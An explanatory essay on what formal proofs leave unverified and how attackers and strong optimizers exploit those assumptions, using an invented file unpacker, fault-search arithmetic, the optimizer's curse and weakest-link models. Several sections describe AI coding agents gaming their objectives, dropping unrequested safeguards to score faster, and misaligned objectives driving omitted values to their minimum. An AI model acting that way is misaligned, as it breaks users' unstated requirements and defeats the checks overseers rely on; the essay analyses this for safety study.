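# Whether adversaries and strong optimizers concentrate failures on what a proof leaves unverified

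## What a proof about a system establishes and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software or hardware behaves as a precise written description requires. Engineers have applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic protocols and a door-entry system for a secure building. The resulting theorem holds only if the written description captures what people wanted, the account of the system's surroundings is accurate, and the unproven software and hardware underneath work. These assumptions sometimes fail by accident. An attacker, or an AI system under strong pressure to score well, may try one after another until it finds one that fails. It is debatable whether this makes a proof worth less than it seems, or more.

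### What the theorem covers

Testing checks a program only on the inputs the tester chooses. By contrast, *QED at Large*, a survey of the field by Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020), says that a correctness proof can show a program behaves as expected for all possible inputs. There are more than 10^240 different 100-byte inputs, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

The proof covers every input without testing them one by one, because it follows the steps of the program. To show that a loop never writes past the end of a block of memory, an engineer states a property that holds before the loop starts, shows that each pass through the loop preserves it, and concludes that it holds after any number of passes on any input. The engineer, or increasingly software, writes this argument in a formal logic, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step. The checker can be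 small. Ringer and colleagues mention one built in 2003 for proofs about machine code that has fewer than 2,700 lines.

Written out for a program P, the theorem has this form:

> If the trusted base is sound, then every execution of P that the environment model admits satisfies the specification.

The *specification* is the precise statement of required behavior. The *environment model* describes the inputs, hardware and surroundings under which the proof holds. The *trusted base* is the unverified software and hardware that must work for the proof to apply, such as the compiler (which turns source code into machine instructions), the processor and the proof checker. One classification that Ringer and colleagues report also includes formal models of components, such as the processor, in the trusted base. It is clearer to separate the model of a processor, which may be inaccurate, from the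 processor itself, which may be faulty.

### An invented program with three parts

Suppose a program unpacks compressed files that people receive from strangers. It has three parts, and only the decompression core has a machine-checked proof. The *file reader* opens the file, interprets its header, passes compressed blocks to the core and writes the results to disk. The *decompression core* turns each block back into the original bytes. The *runtime*, which both rely on, allocates memory and connects the program to the operating system.

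The core's specification has two clauses. For every input block, the core either reports an error or returns exactly the bytes that the formal definition of the file format assigns to that block; and it never reads or writes memory outside the blocks it has received. The theorem covers blocks that no tester would have thought of, and malformed ones too. It also depends on a good deal that nobody has proved:

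| What the core's proof takes for granted | Where the assumption belongs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The formal definition of the format matches the format in use | Specification | Somebody copied the standard wrongly, and the core returns the wrong bytes exactly as specified |
| Correct bytes and safe memory access are all that users need from the core | Specification | A file of a few kilobytes expands, correctly, to hundreds of gigabytes and fills the disk |
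| The reader passes the true length of each block | Environment model | The reader copies a length from the file's header without checking it |
| Nothing else alters a block while the core reads it | Environment model | Another process shares the memory and changes it halfway through |
| The compiler translates the core faithfully | Trusted base | An optimization deletes a check on array bounds |
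| The runtime hands out memory that is really free | Trusted base | Two parts of the program receive the same block |
| The processor and memory chips work as documented | Trusted base | A bit flips |
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | Trusted base | A bug in the checker lets a false step through |

The reader can also fail in ways that none of these rows cover. If it writes an unpacked file over a system file, the core's theorem remains true but does not prevent the overwrite.

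seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a published list of the same kind for a real operating-system kernel. It includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of code that run while the kernel starts up, hardware that nobody has tampered with, and devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes in addition that the hardware model captures every channel through which information can travel. The developers state that they know this to be false, since timing lies outside the model, so their conclusion extends only to the channels inside it. They think an error in the proof checker much less likely to cause trouble than a failure of the assumptions about code and hardware. Assumptions can also come off such a list. On some processor types the compiler is no longer on seL4's, because a further automatic proof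 connects the source code to the machine code that the compiler produced.

### Three gaps, of which a proof closes one

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a vocabulary for sorting these failures. It describes software development as a loop in which a developer or an AI agent revises a program until an evaluator, which may be a test suite, a human reviewer or a proof, accepts it. The evaluator checks the program against recorded requirements (the specification, where these are formal) under a model of the environment. People, however, want the program to do what they intended in the real world. The paper identifies three gaps that can result.

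The *evaluation gap* is open when the evaluator accepts a program that violates the requirements on some execution inside the model. Testing usually leaves it open because tests cover few executions. A sound proof closes it if the proof system and its trusted base are correct.

The *requirement gap* is the difference between the recorded requirements and what people intended. It can come from omission, ambiguity, conflicting demands, or a change of mind. *Trusting Computations* (2012), a paper on proofs about numerical programs, gives a simple example. Suppose the specification of a random-number generator requires only a function that takes no input and returns a value between 0 and 1. A function that always returns the same number satisfies the specification, and a proof that it does would be valid. In the unpacker example, the file that fills the disk exploits a requirement gap.

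The *model gap* is the difference between the environment model and the real world, and it includes the unchecked block length. Krentsel and colleagues also include any false assumption about how source code becomes running behavior. The trusted base spans two of their gaps, because a compiler error belongs to the model gap, while an unsound proof checker would leave the evaluation gap open.

Fixing one of these gaps does not fix the others. A more accurate model of how the reader behaves would not add an output size limit to the specification, and such a limit would not address false lengths.

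Krentsel and colleagues argue that a proof generally cannot also close the requirement and model gaps. The requirement gap remains because intent is partly tacit. People can often judge a behavior when they see it but could not have stated the rule beforehand, and they change their minds as they use the system. The argument for the model gap is closer to a logical one, since reasoning inside a model cannot establish that the model omits nothing relevant. Adding detail only produces a larger model with the same problem. They allow for exceptions where both intent and the world are tightly bounded. For example, a specification for a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers can state the required sum for all 65,536 pairs of inputs. If that sum is all anybody wants, both gaps close, but they open again once heat or timing matters.

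This argument doesn't establish how large the gaps are, and a gap that nobody can certify as closed may still be too small to cause harm in practice. But people who build proof tools generally accept that the limit exists. *ShannonProver* (2026), which presents a system that automates cryptographic proofs, warns that users may mistake an accepted proof for an unconditional guarantee about a deployed system, and tells them to review the specification and the theorem statements themselves.

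### Chance and a hostile opponent

A flaw in an assumption does damage only under conditions that expose it. Krentsel and colleagues point out that when an evaluator wrongly accepts a program, the conditions that would expose the program's flaw may never occur in use. How often such conditions occur depends on what causes them.

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) distinguishes accidental failures from failures caused by an adversary, a distinction security engineers still use. The paper is about cryptographic protocols, in which computers identify each other by exchanging some two to five messages. Researchers kept finding errors in well-known protocols, in one case after twelve years and in another after seventeen, even though programs this short should be easy to get right. Anderson and Needham attributed the difficulty to the adversary. Ordinary engineering deals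 with what they called Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident, while a network under an adversary's control is Satan's computer, which gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment.

In one of their cases, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The machines held the key and could check the PIN themselves. A criminal with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He then taught the trick to others. He didn't need to break the encryption, because nothing in the design tied the PIN to the account number. A scratch on the strip might conceivably have altered an account number too, but only an attacker would deliberately choose a valid account and repeat the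 theft.

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguished a reliable program, which must work despite random errors, from a secure one, which must work against an intelligent and malicious adversary who tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time, again and again.

Applied to the unpacker, a false block length is a rare event if damage in transit is its only source, and most damaged files will merely fail to open. Someone who writes the file on purpose can put the false length in every copy and choose the value that does the most harm. (How much this raises the rate of failure depends on the number of tries, a matter of arithmetic.)

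This kind of search does not require malice. An *adversary* searches for inputs that make a system fail, whereas an *optimizer* searches for designs or actions that score well and causes failures only where they raise the score. Krentsel and colleagues stress that an AI coding agent can exploit an omission in the requirements without deception or intent to evade the check. An agent that keeps the fastest version of a program will keep one that skips an unwritten requirement if skipping it makes that version the fastest.

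Anderson and Needham's remedy was for designers to state explicitly their goals, their starting assumptions and any properties of an algorithm that an attacker could use. They valued formal logic largely because it also made designers be explicit. In their experience, most of the work was writing a protocol down formally, and after that an error was usually obvious.

### How a proof fits into a safety case

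Engineers in regulated industries already have a document where such assumptions belong, the *safety case*. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for the UK Ministry of Defence, defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for frontier AI systems. A proof is one kind of evidence a safety case can include. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal methods alongside testing, comparison with benchmarks and expert judgment.

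Rushby (2013) explains in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* that formal verification derives a conclusion from premises it takes as given, so the wider case must also justify the premises and show that the conclusion bears on the claim people care about. In his small example with three hazards, formal verification is the evidence that one has been eliminated. The evidence for the other two is fault-tree analysis, which combines the probabilities of component faults and gives results below one in a million a year for the catastrophic hazard and below one in a thousand for the major one. The argument that the system is safe because each hazard is under control also assumes that these are all the hazards, and no part of the formal verification supports that premise. Rushby separates doubt about the logic, which a proof tool can largely remove, from doubt about what people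 know of the system, which needs human review. He does not discuss how the fault-tree figures apply to adversaries. A probability per year describes faults that occur regardless of their effect, so it gives little guidance about someone who is trying to cause the combination of faults.

Even the proven claim needs informal support, so *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle* (2019) offers a pattern that splits a requirement into three claims: the formal model is valid, the formal requirement captures the informal one, and a proof establishes the formal requirement. Only the third is mathematical. The other two usually rest on an account of how people checked them. Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues (2020), in *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM*, conclude that such cases can never become fully formal. They applied the approach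 to Tokeneer, the door-entry system, whose original developers had written a formal specification and passed an independent security assessment. Foster and colleagues still found that the specification lacked a few conditions that their proofs needed. This suggests that careful, well-reviewed specifications have omissions, though it isn't evidence that an intruder could have entered the building.

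A safety case for the unpacker might claim that opening a stranger's file cannot give the stranger control of the machine. It would support that claim with the theorem about the core, a review of the format's formal definition, test results for the reader, and the runtime's record in other programs. An attacker can target whichever of these is weakest.

### Location, frequency and value

The claim that search concentrates failures on what a proof leaves unverified runs together three questions that can have different answers.

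*Location* concerns where the remaining failures lie. By definition, the core cannot violate its specification if all the assumptions hold, so any remaining failure must involve the reader, a false assumption or something the specification left out. But we need evidence to tell whether search concentrates failures on a few assumptions that accidents would seldom reach.

*Frequency* is how often failures happen, and it is not determined by where they happen. Suppose the unpacker used to fail ten times a year, nine times through the core and once through the reader, and a proof then rules out every failure in the core. If all ten failures were accidents, one a year remains. If attackers caused all ten, and they now turn to the reader and find it just as easy to attack, ten a year remain. Every remaining failure is in the reader in both cases, even though there are ten times as many in the second.

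*Value* is the harm that the proof prevents, weighed against the effort it takes and what that effort would achieve elsewhere. The first correctness proofs for an operating-system kernel took around 20 person-years, according to Ringer and colleagues. Value depends on the severity of failures as well as their frequency, since ten crashes a year may be preferable to one theft of data.

There are three competing views on how search affects the value of proven components. One is that search makes them less valuable, because a searcher turns to whatever has no proof. Another is that search makes them more valuable, because a guarantee over all inputs does not weaken as a searcher tries more of them. The third is that their value depends on how hard the remaining assumptions are to break, relative to the searcher's resources.

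## How searching for failures differs from waiting for them

If a proof is sound, every remaining failure lies outside what it covers, whether an accident or an attacker causes it. The location of failures is therefore poor evidence that someone searched for them. Searching changes how often these failures occur, and in the simplest case a short formula gives the size of the change.

### Many blind tries

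Let e be the share of inputs that make a system fail, and suppose somebody tries n inputs, picking each at random and independently of the others. One try avoids failure with probability 1 − e. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so all n tries avoid it with probability (1 − e)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

> 1 − (1 − e)^n

When e is small, the chance of at least one failure depends almost entirely on en, the expected number of failures. If en is far below 1, that chance is roughly en. At en = 1 it is about 63%, and at en = 10 it is 99.995%.

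Suppose that engineers verify part of a system and thereby cut the failing share from one input in a thousand to one in a million:

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one failure if 1 input in 1,000 fails | Chance if 1 input in 1,000,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

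For a person who opens one random file, the work has made failure a thousand times less likely. For someone who makes 10,000 tries, it reduces the chance of finding at least one failure from near certainty to about 1%. For someone who makes 10 million tries, which takes less than three hours at a thousand tries per second, it makes almost no difference to that chance.

Even in that last case, the improvement makes failures take more tries to find. Every blind searcher needs an average of 1/e tries to find the first failure, and that average has risen from a thousand to a million. Whether the increase matters depends on the resources each try takes and how many tries the searcher can make.

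Ordinary use can also add up to millions of tries. If 10 million people each open one random file, somebody will almost certainly encounter a failure whether the failing share, e, is one in a thousand or one in a million. But the lower share reduces the number of people harmed from about 10,000 to about 10, because one person's failure doesn't make the next person's more likely. An attacker who finds a single file that works can send it to all 10 million, and the number of victims then no longer depends on e. The risk from accidents therefore depends on the expected number of failures, en, while the risk from a searcher who can repeat a success depends on the chance of finding at least one, which is close to 1 once en passes about 5.

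The formula assumes that nobody stops the searcher, but some defenses limit n without changing e. A computer could quickly try all 10,000 four-digit PINs, but a cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong guesses limits a thief to a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding the right one. A thief with 10,000 stolen cards gets 30,000 guesses and has about a 95% chance of opening at least one account.

It also assumes that e is a known and fixed number. Suppose that across many verified programs one input in a million fails on average. Perhaps every program fails on one input in a million. Or perhaps one program in a thousand rests on a false assumption and fails on one input in a thousand, while the others never fail at all. A person who picks a program and an input at random runs the same risk either way. A searcher who makes 10 million tries against one program does not: if every program has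 the rare flaw, the search almost certainly succeeds, whereas if only one program in a thousand has any flaw, it succeeds about 0.1% of the time. Many of the assumptions behind a proof are of this all-or-nothing kind. Either somebody copied the definition of the file format correctly or they made a mistake, and no amount of searching will turn up a mistake that nobody made. (Real systems also have several components, each with its own failing share.)

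### Tries that build on earlier ones

Blind guessing is the slowest way to search. A searcher who can see how close each try came needs far fewer of them.

Suppose the unpacker's file reader contains faulty code that runs only when a file begins with four particular bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, ways to fill those four positions. Ten million random tries would have about a 0.2% chance of reaching the fault. But if the reader checks the bytes one at a time and the searcher can see how far it got, the searcher can find each byte separately. The searcher varies the first byte until it passes the check, which takes at most 256 tries, then keeps that byte and varies the second. Finding all four bytes this way takes at most 1,024 tries.

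Each round raises the odds that the next will reach the fault. Among files with the right first byte, one in 16.8 million reaches it; with two bytes right, one in 65,536 does, and with three, one in 256. More generally, if a failure needs k separate conditions, each of which a random try meets with probability p, a searcher without feedback needs about 1/p^k tries on average, which grows exponentially with k. A searcher who can confirm the conditions one by one needs about k/p, which grows only in proportion to k.

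Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Many fuzzing tools use this kind of feedback. They record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep any input that reaches new code, and alter the kept inputs to generate the next ones.

How much this helps depends on whether partial success is visible. If the reader compares all four bytes at once and reports only a match or a mismatch, the fuzzer is back to 4.3 billion possibilities. Designers of password checks aim for this, so that a guess with seven of eight characters correct looks the same as one with none. But someone with the reader's source code can look up the four bytes and needs only one try.

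Testers usually estimate the share e from random inputs, so it predicts accidental failures reasonably well but is a poor guide to how hard a failure is to find by searching. In this example, one file in 4.3 billion is the right figure for random damage to those bytes, but it overstates the work of a guided searcher by a factor of about four million.

### A random error in a program that was ready for it

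An attacker who cannot control a fault may still control what it hits. Govindavajhala and Appel (2003) demonstrated this in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, on a system whose protection relied partly on proofs.

Java programs run inside a virtual machine, software that checks a program and then executes it. The virtual machines in the experiment ran untrusted programs in the same area of memory as their own trusted code. *Type checking* kept the two apart. Every piece of data has a type, and the checker accepts a program only if it never treats data of one type as data of another. A program that follows this rule cannot access memory that does not belong to it. Researchers had proved that Java's type system is sound, and had machine-checked proofs for subsets of the language.

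Govindavajhala and Appel point out that all of those proofs assume that the computer faithfully executes its instructions. A cosmic ray passing through a memory chip can flip a bit, so that the program reads back something other than what it wrote. In the unpacker's table, this is a failure of the trusted base. An earlier study had suggested that the danger was small. It found that an error in the memory holding the instructions of ssh, a program for logging in to remote computers, would compromise security with a probability of about 0.1%.

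Unlike ssh, the program Govindavajhala and Appel wrote was designed to exploit memory errors. Its code obeyed every rule, so it passed the type check. It then filled memory with data arranged so that most single-bit errors would leave it holding an item whose real type differed from the one the checker had approved, and waited for an error to occur. One such mismatch was enough for the program to take complete control of the virtual machine.

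They calculated the success rate from the layout they achieved. On a machine where IBM's virtual machine occupied 467 megabytes, the program could place about 105 million suitable references (stored addresses of data), and an error in any of 26 of the 32 bits in each reference would be enough for the attack to succeed. That made 2.7 billion of the 3.9 billion bits usable, a success rate of 70% for errors in the program's own memory. In another experiment, they flipped random bits anywhere in a smaller machine's physical memory, including the large part that the program did not occupy. The program took over IBM's virtual machine in 998 of 3,032 trials, or 33%, and Sun's in 112 of 292, or 38%. Their formula had predicted 32% and 34%.

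They also produced real errors by heating the memory chips with a lamp. They had predicted that 71% of attempts would take over the machine before it crashed, and the success rate in about 15 trials against IBM's virtual machine was roughly the same. Fifteen trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they show that the effect isn't an artifact of flipping bits with software.

The 0.1% and 70% figures are not directly comparable, because one concerns errors in a program's instructions and the other errors in its data. But the errors were equally random in both studies, and the main reason for the jump is clearly that somebody had chosen the program they struck in the study that found 70%. An engineer who knew only how often memory chips fail, and how seldom such failures had done harm, would have judged the type checker's guarantee safe in practice, and would have been right about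 programs that nobody had prepared to exploit them.

An attacker without access to the machine has to wait for a natural error, which Govindavajhala and Appel thought would take several months on a desktop computer of the time. Attacking more machines shortens the wait. If each machine had one error every six months, a program running on a thousand machines would be exposed to five or six errors a day. If a third of those errors were usable, the program would take over about two machines a day.

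Their preferred remedy was memory that detects and corrects its own errors, which uses 72 bits to store every 64 bits of data. Such memory makes the proofs' assumption about hardware more nearly true without changing the proofs. But they warned that engineers normally design error correction for natural faults. The usual kind detects any one or two wrong bits in a word but can miss three. Three at once are extremely unlikely if errors are rare and independent, but an attacker who can induce errors may be able to make them frequent and correlated. So they also recommended that the system log corrected errors and shut down, or at least stop running untrusted programs, if several occur in a short time.

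### Selection without malice

Suppose the AI coding agent that keeps the fastest version of a program writes 10,000 versions of the unpacker, and one in a thousand omits a safeguard that nobody wrote into the requirements. If the omission has no effect on speed, the chance that the chosen version has it is 0.1%, no matter how many versions the agent writes. If the omission slows the program down, the chance is lower. But if the omission makes a version faster than all the versions that include the safeguard, the agent will choose a defective version whenever it has written one, which by the formula above happens 99.995% of the time. This last case is specification gaming, and it results simply from generating many candidates and keeping the fastest.

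A milder effect occurs even when no candidate is defective. People choosing among options usually have only estimates of how good each one is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if they always pick the option with the highest estimate, their choice will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero. The top option ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happened to err in its favor.

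Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes two steps. Call the option with the highest estimate "chosen" and the option with the highest true value "best" (they may be the same). Then:

> estimate(chosen) − true(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − true(best) ≥ estimate(best) − true(best)

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is truly better than the best one, and the right-hand one because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. Since the estimates are unbiased, the expression at the far right averages zero, so the chosen option is overrated by zero or more on average.

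The effect grows with the number of options, but slowly when the errors follow a normal distribution. Smith and Winkler considered options that are all equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the best-looking of three is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the best-looking of ten by 1.54. For larger numbers, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the average largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)^4. The result is 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 options and 4.9 for a million.

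If the options really are equal, choosing any of them does no harm, but believing the estimate can. Suppose that the agent has a proof of memory safety for each of 1,000 versions, and that it uses a short test to estimate how often each will crash for other reasons. It keeps the version with the lowest estimate. The proof for that version still holds, because selection cannot make a true theorem false. But the estimated crash rate is too low, and somebody who relies on it may leave out a backup that the true rate would justify. Selection has put all of the exaggeration into the unproved part, although nothing in the process was aimed at that part.

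The overrating shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced their original figures, which overstated how quickly it shrinks. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of the error apart, the expected overrating is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 in the original paper. When the true values lie three standard deviations apart, it drops to 0.07, and the highest estimate identifies the best option 98% of the time.

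Shared errors also reduce this overrating. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the option chosen for its higher estimate is overrated. If the two errors always coincide, the chance is 50%, and there is no overrating on average. The same reasoning applies to a false assumption in an environment model. If it raises every design's estimated performance by the same amount, it doesn't affect which design an optimizer selects, so the dangerous assumptions are those that raise some designs' estimates more than others.

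Smith and Winkler suggest combining each estimate with a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth. This removes the bias if the prior is right. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from, which is a fair question about any system that is the first of its kind.

An option chosen for its high score can be overrated and still be a good choice. Suppose true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. The highest-scoring of 1,000 options then scores, on average, about 4.6 standard deviations of quality above the mean. Half of that is true quality and half is error, so the option is about 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical one. Choosing from more options increases both the winner's expected quality and its expected error.

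That even split depends on the shapes of the two distributions. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarize recent mathematical results on what happens as selection gets stronger. An extremely high score can come from extreme quality or extreme error, so the outcome depends on which has the *heavier tail*, meaning which takes extreme values more often. If quality does, strong selection continues to find good options. As the tail of the error grows heavier relative to that of quality, further selection becomes useless and then harmful, because the scores of the top options become nearly all error. In some cases expected quality falls without limit. Maier and colleagues note that these results hold for particular families of distributions.

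They then argue that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems, because nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody can check the tails in advance. It's true that nobody can check, but that alone doesn't make the unfavorable case likely. They also argue that the gap between score and goal can grow along any of the many dimensions the score ignores.

### What an objective leaves out

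Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent whose objective omits some of what people value. In the model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people prefer more of each. The agent's objective covers only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each one it covers. Every attribute has a lowest possible value and uses some of a limited supply of resources. The agent keeps changing the state until its objective is as high as those resources allow.

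If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the agent could still raise the score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources on one the score includes, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best arrangement sets all four to 5, for a total of 20. An agent that maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement ends with those two at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their plot,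 the agent starts with high diversity and well-being, and overall value rises for a while as the agent improves revenue and engagement, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

In this example the loss has a limit because nothing can fall below zero. Their main theorem gives conditions under which there is no such limit:

- For every level of overall value, the feasible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
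- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

For any level of overall value, however low, the agent eventually pushes overall value to that level or below if the conditions hold and the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. This is true for any method of optimization and any objective that omits at least one attribute. The boundedness condition is also necessary for a result this general. Without it, an agent could maximize some incomplete objective while overall value kept returning to an acceptable level. Diminishing returns, together with some technical requirements, are enough to satisfy the condition. People then gain less and less from each further unit of resources spent on a covered attribute, while the omitted attributes keep falling to supply those resources.

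In the unpacker, the shared resource might be time. Every check takes a little, so an agent that scores versions only on speed has a reason to drop any check whose removal doesn't lower the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent must leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were, and its objective weighs the covered attributes as people do, every gain in score is a real gain. A proof can impose this condition for properties that somebody has specified. If the checker rejects every version that might write outside its memory, the agent cannot trade memory safety for speed. It can still drop a limit on output size, because nobody asked for a proof of that limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell think it is difficult to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

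They also analyze an arrangement in which people revise the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if each new objective covers the attributes people care most about at that moment, the agent wastes no resources, and the agent changes the world slowly relative to how often people revise the objective. Without the assumption about waste, the best guarantee is zero improvement, which people get by switching the agent off immediately.

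The theorem describes the eventual result of unlimited optimization but doesn't estimate how soon the losses begin. It also depends on competition for resources, so it doesn't apply to an omitted property that takes no resources to preserve and whose loss would gain the agent nothing.

### An error that is small for every option

There is a case in which an optimizer can do only limited damage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, include a short derivation of it in their analysis of how AI might contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose that the score of every available option differs from its true value by at most d. Let "chosen" be the option with the highest score and "best" the one with the highest true value. Then:

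> true(best) ≤ score(best) + d ≤ score(chosen) + d ≤ true(chosen) + 2d

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one uses the fact that the chosen option has the highest score. The chosen option is therefore worth at most 2d less than the truly best one. The worst case arises when the score is d too low for the best option and d too high for a rival. If d is 1, options worth 10 and 8 could both score 9, and the tie could go to the worse one.

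The optimizer loses no more than 2d however many options it compares. In the optimizer's curse, by contrast, the overrating tends to grow as options are added, because normal errors have no upper limit and a longer list gives more chances for a large one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is consistent with the bound, because no d covers every option if an omitted attribute can fall without limit while the score ignores it.

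Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the limit must hold for every option an optimizer could choose, because an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger on the options that optimization reaches. They add that even a valid limit does not guarantee safety if the measure of true value omits a critical constraint or represents severe outcomes poorly.

A proof can establish a statement about every option, which testing usually cannot. Engineers prove such bounds when both quantities have formal definitions, for example that a fast approximate calculation stays within a given distance of the exact result for all inputs in some range. In the 2d bound, one of the two quantities is what people actually want. No theorem connects that to a score until somebody has written a formal definition of it, and the proof then covers only that definition.

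## The case that proven parts become less valuable

Each part of a system adds its own accidental failures, so a proof that rules out one part's failures lowers the total, even if many other parts can still fail. But an attacker who wants control of a machine needs only one way in and will usually choose an easy one. A proof that blocks a way in the attacker was not going to use does not stop the attack. On this view, a proven component is worth less against attackers than the record of accidents would suggest.

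### The cheapest way in

In his course notes, Wagner, in *Principles for Building Secure Systems*, advises measuring security by the effort an attacker would need to break a system. Suppose that a system has n parts, that breaking any one of them gives the attacker everything, and that breaking part i costs c_i. An attacker who knows all the costs pays only the lowest:

> cost of attack = min(c_1, c_2, …, c_n)

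Now suppose that a proof about one part raises the cost of breaking it from c to c′, and let m be the lowest cost among the other parts. The cost of attack rises by:

> min(c′, m) − min(c, m)

This is zero if some other part was already at least as easy to break. Otherwise it is at most m − c, no matter how strong the proof is.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, calls this the weakest-link case and compares it to a city wall that protects only as well as its lowest point. His model concerns defenders' effort, not attackers' costs. When each defender pays for their own effort, nobody gains by making more effort than the person who cares least about the result. If the developers of the unpacker's file reader won't improve it, the core's developers have little reason to pay for a proof.

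*The Convenience Store Analogy*, in Dr. Dobb's, describes network traffic encrypted with a protocol that could be broken, but only with a lot of computation and some knowledge of cryptography. A clever attacker would instead look for a programming flaw in one of the two computers and read the data before encryption or after decryption. Longer encryption keys would therefore do little to protect most systems in use.

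Card fraud shows the same shift on a national scale. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes how fraud changed after British banks replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals took cloned British cards to foreign cash machines that lacked the new checks, and losses from purchases made without the card rose much more than the banks had forecast. This shows how quickly attackers can move to what defenders have left alone, though it doesn't show that total losses stayed level, and the new checks were not formal proofs.

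The formula gives the value of a proof at one moment, and that value can change when defenders work on other parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking the unpacker costs $5,000 through the reader, $20,000 through the core and $200,000 through the runtime:

| Work done | Reader | Core | Runtime | Cost of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Proof of the core | $5,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $5,000 |
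| New reader | $300,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Both | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The proof adds nothing if the developers stop there, but it adds $180,000 if they also replace the reader. Some of the steps in raising a minimum look useless on their own.

Attacks can show defenders which weakness to fix next. In Böhme and Moore's model, the attacker always exploits the cheapest profitable weakness, and the defender, who is unsure of the attacker's costs, can repair it afterwards. At moderate uncertainty, defenders who can make repairs start with fewer defenses than those who must choose everything in advance. They suffer more attacks but get a better return on what they spend. This favors repair more than proof, because a proof is done before anyone has seen where attackers go, although repair can't undo the theft of a secret.

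Defenders often don't know which part is cheapest to break. Suppose a system has ten parts, and the cost of breaking each is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. The cheapest then costs about $9,100 on average. If the developers pick a part blindly and a proof puts it out of reach, the average rises to $10,000. The proof doesn't raise the attacker's cost in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth it protects the cheapest part and raises the cost by about $9,100 on average. The average gain is 10%, which is also the share of accidents the proof would prevent if each part caused a tenth of them. So the weakest-link formula does not by itself make a blindly chosen proof a poor investment on average, though it does make the gain much less predictable.

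The attacker in the formula also knows what it costs to break each part, which real attackers seldom do. Suppose an attacker picks one of the unpacker's three parts at random and can spend up to $50,000 attacking it. Before the proof, two of the parts can be broken for that amount, so the attempt succeeds two times in three. After the proof, only one can, so the attempt succeeds one time in three. An attacker who can afford to try all three parts succeeds with or without the proof.

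Learning the costs is especially hard for criminals who attack people in bulk. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the names are worth. Herley adds in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that if defenders really had to block every attack, almost every security measure would have zero marginal benefit, because doing less than everything would be the same as doing nothing. Yet most people ignore most precautions and aren't regularly harmed. There are far too few attackers for each of the two billion internet users to face a determined one.

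This objection is weaker for flaws in widely used software. An attacker has to learn the name of each user's dog separately, but every copy of the unpacker has the same faulty reader, so the attacker can study it once and use the result everywhere. Herley also accepts the strict model for high-assurance settings, where people are most likely to pay for proofs.

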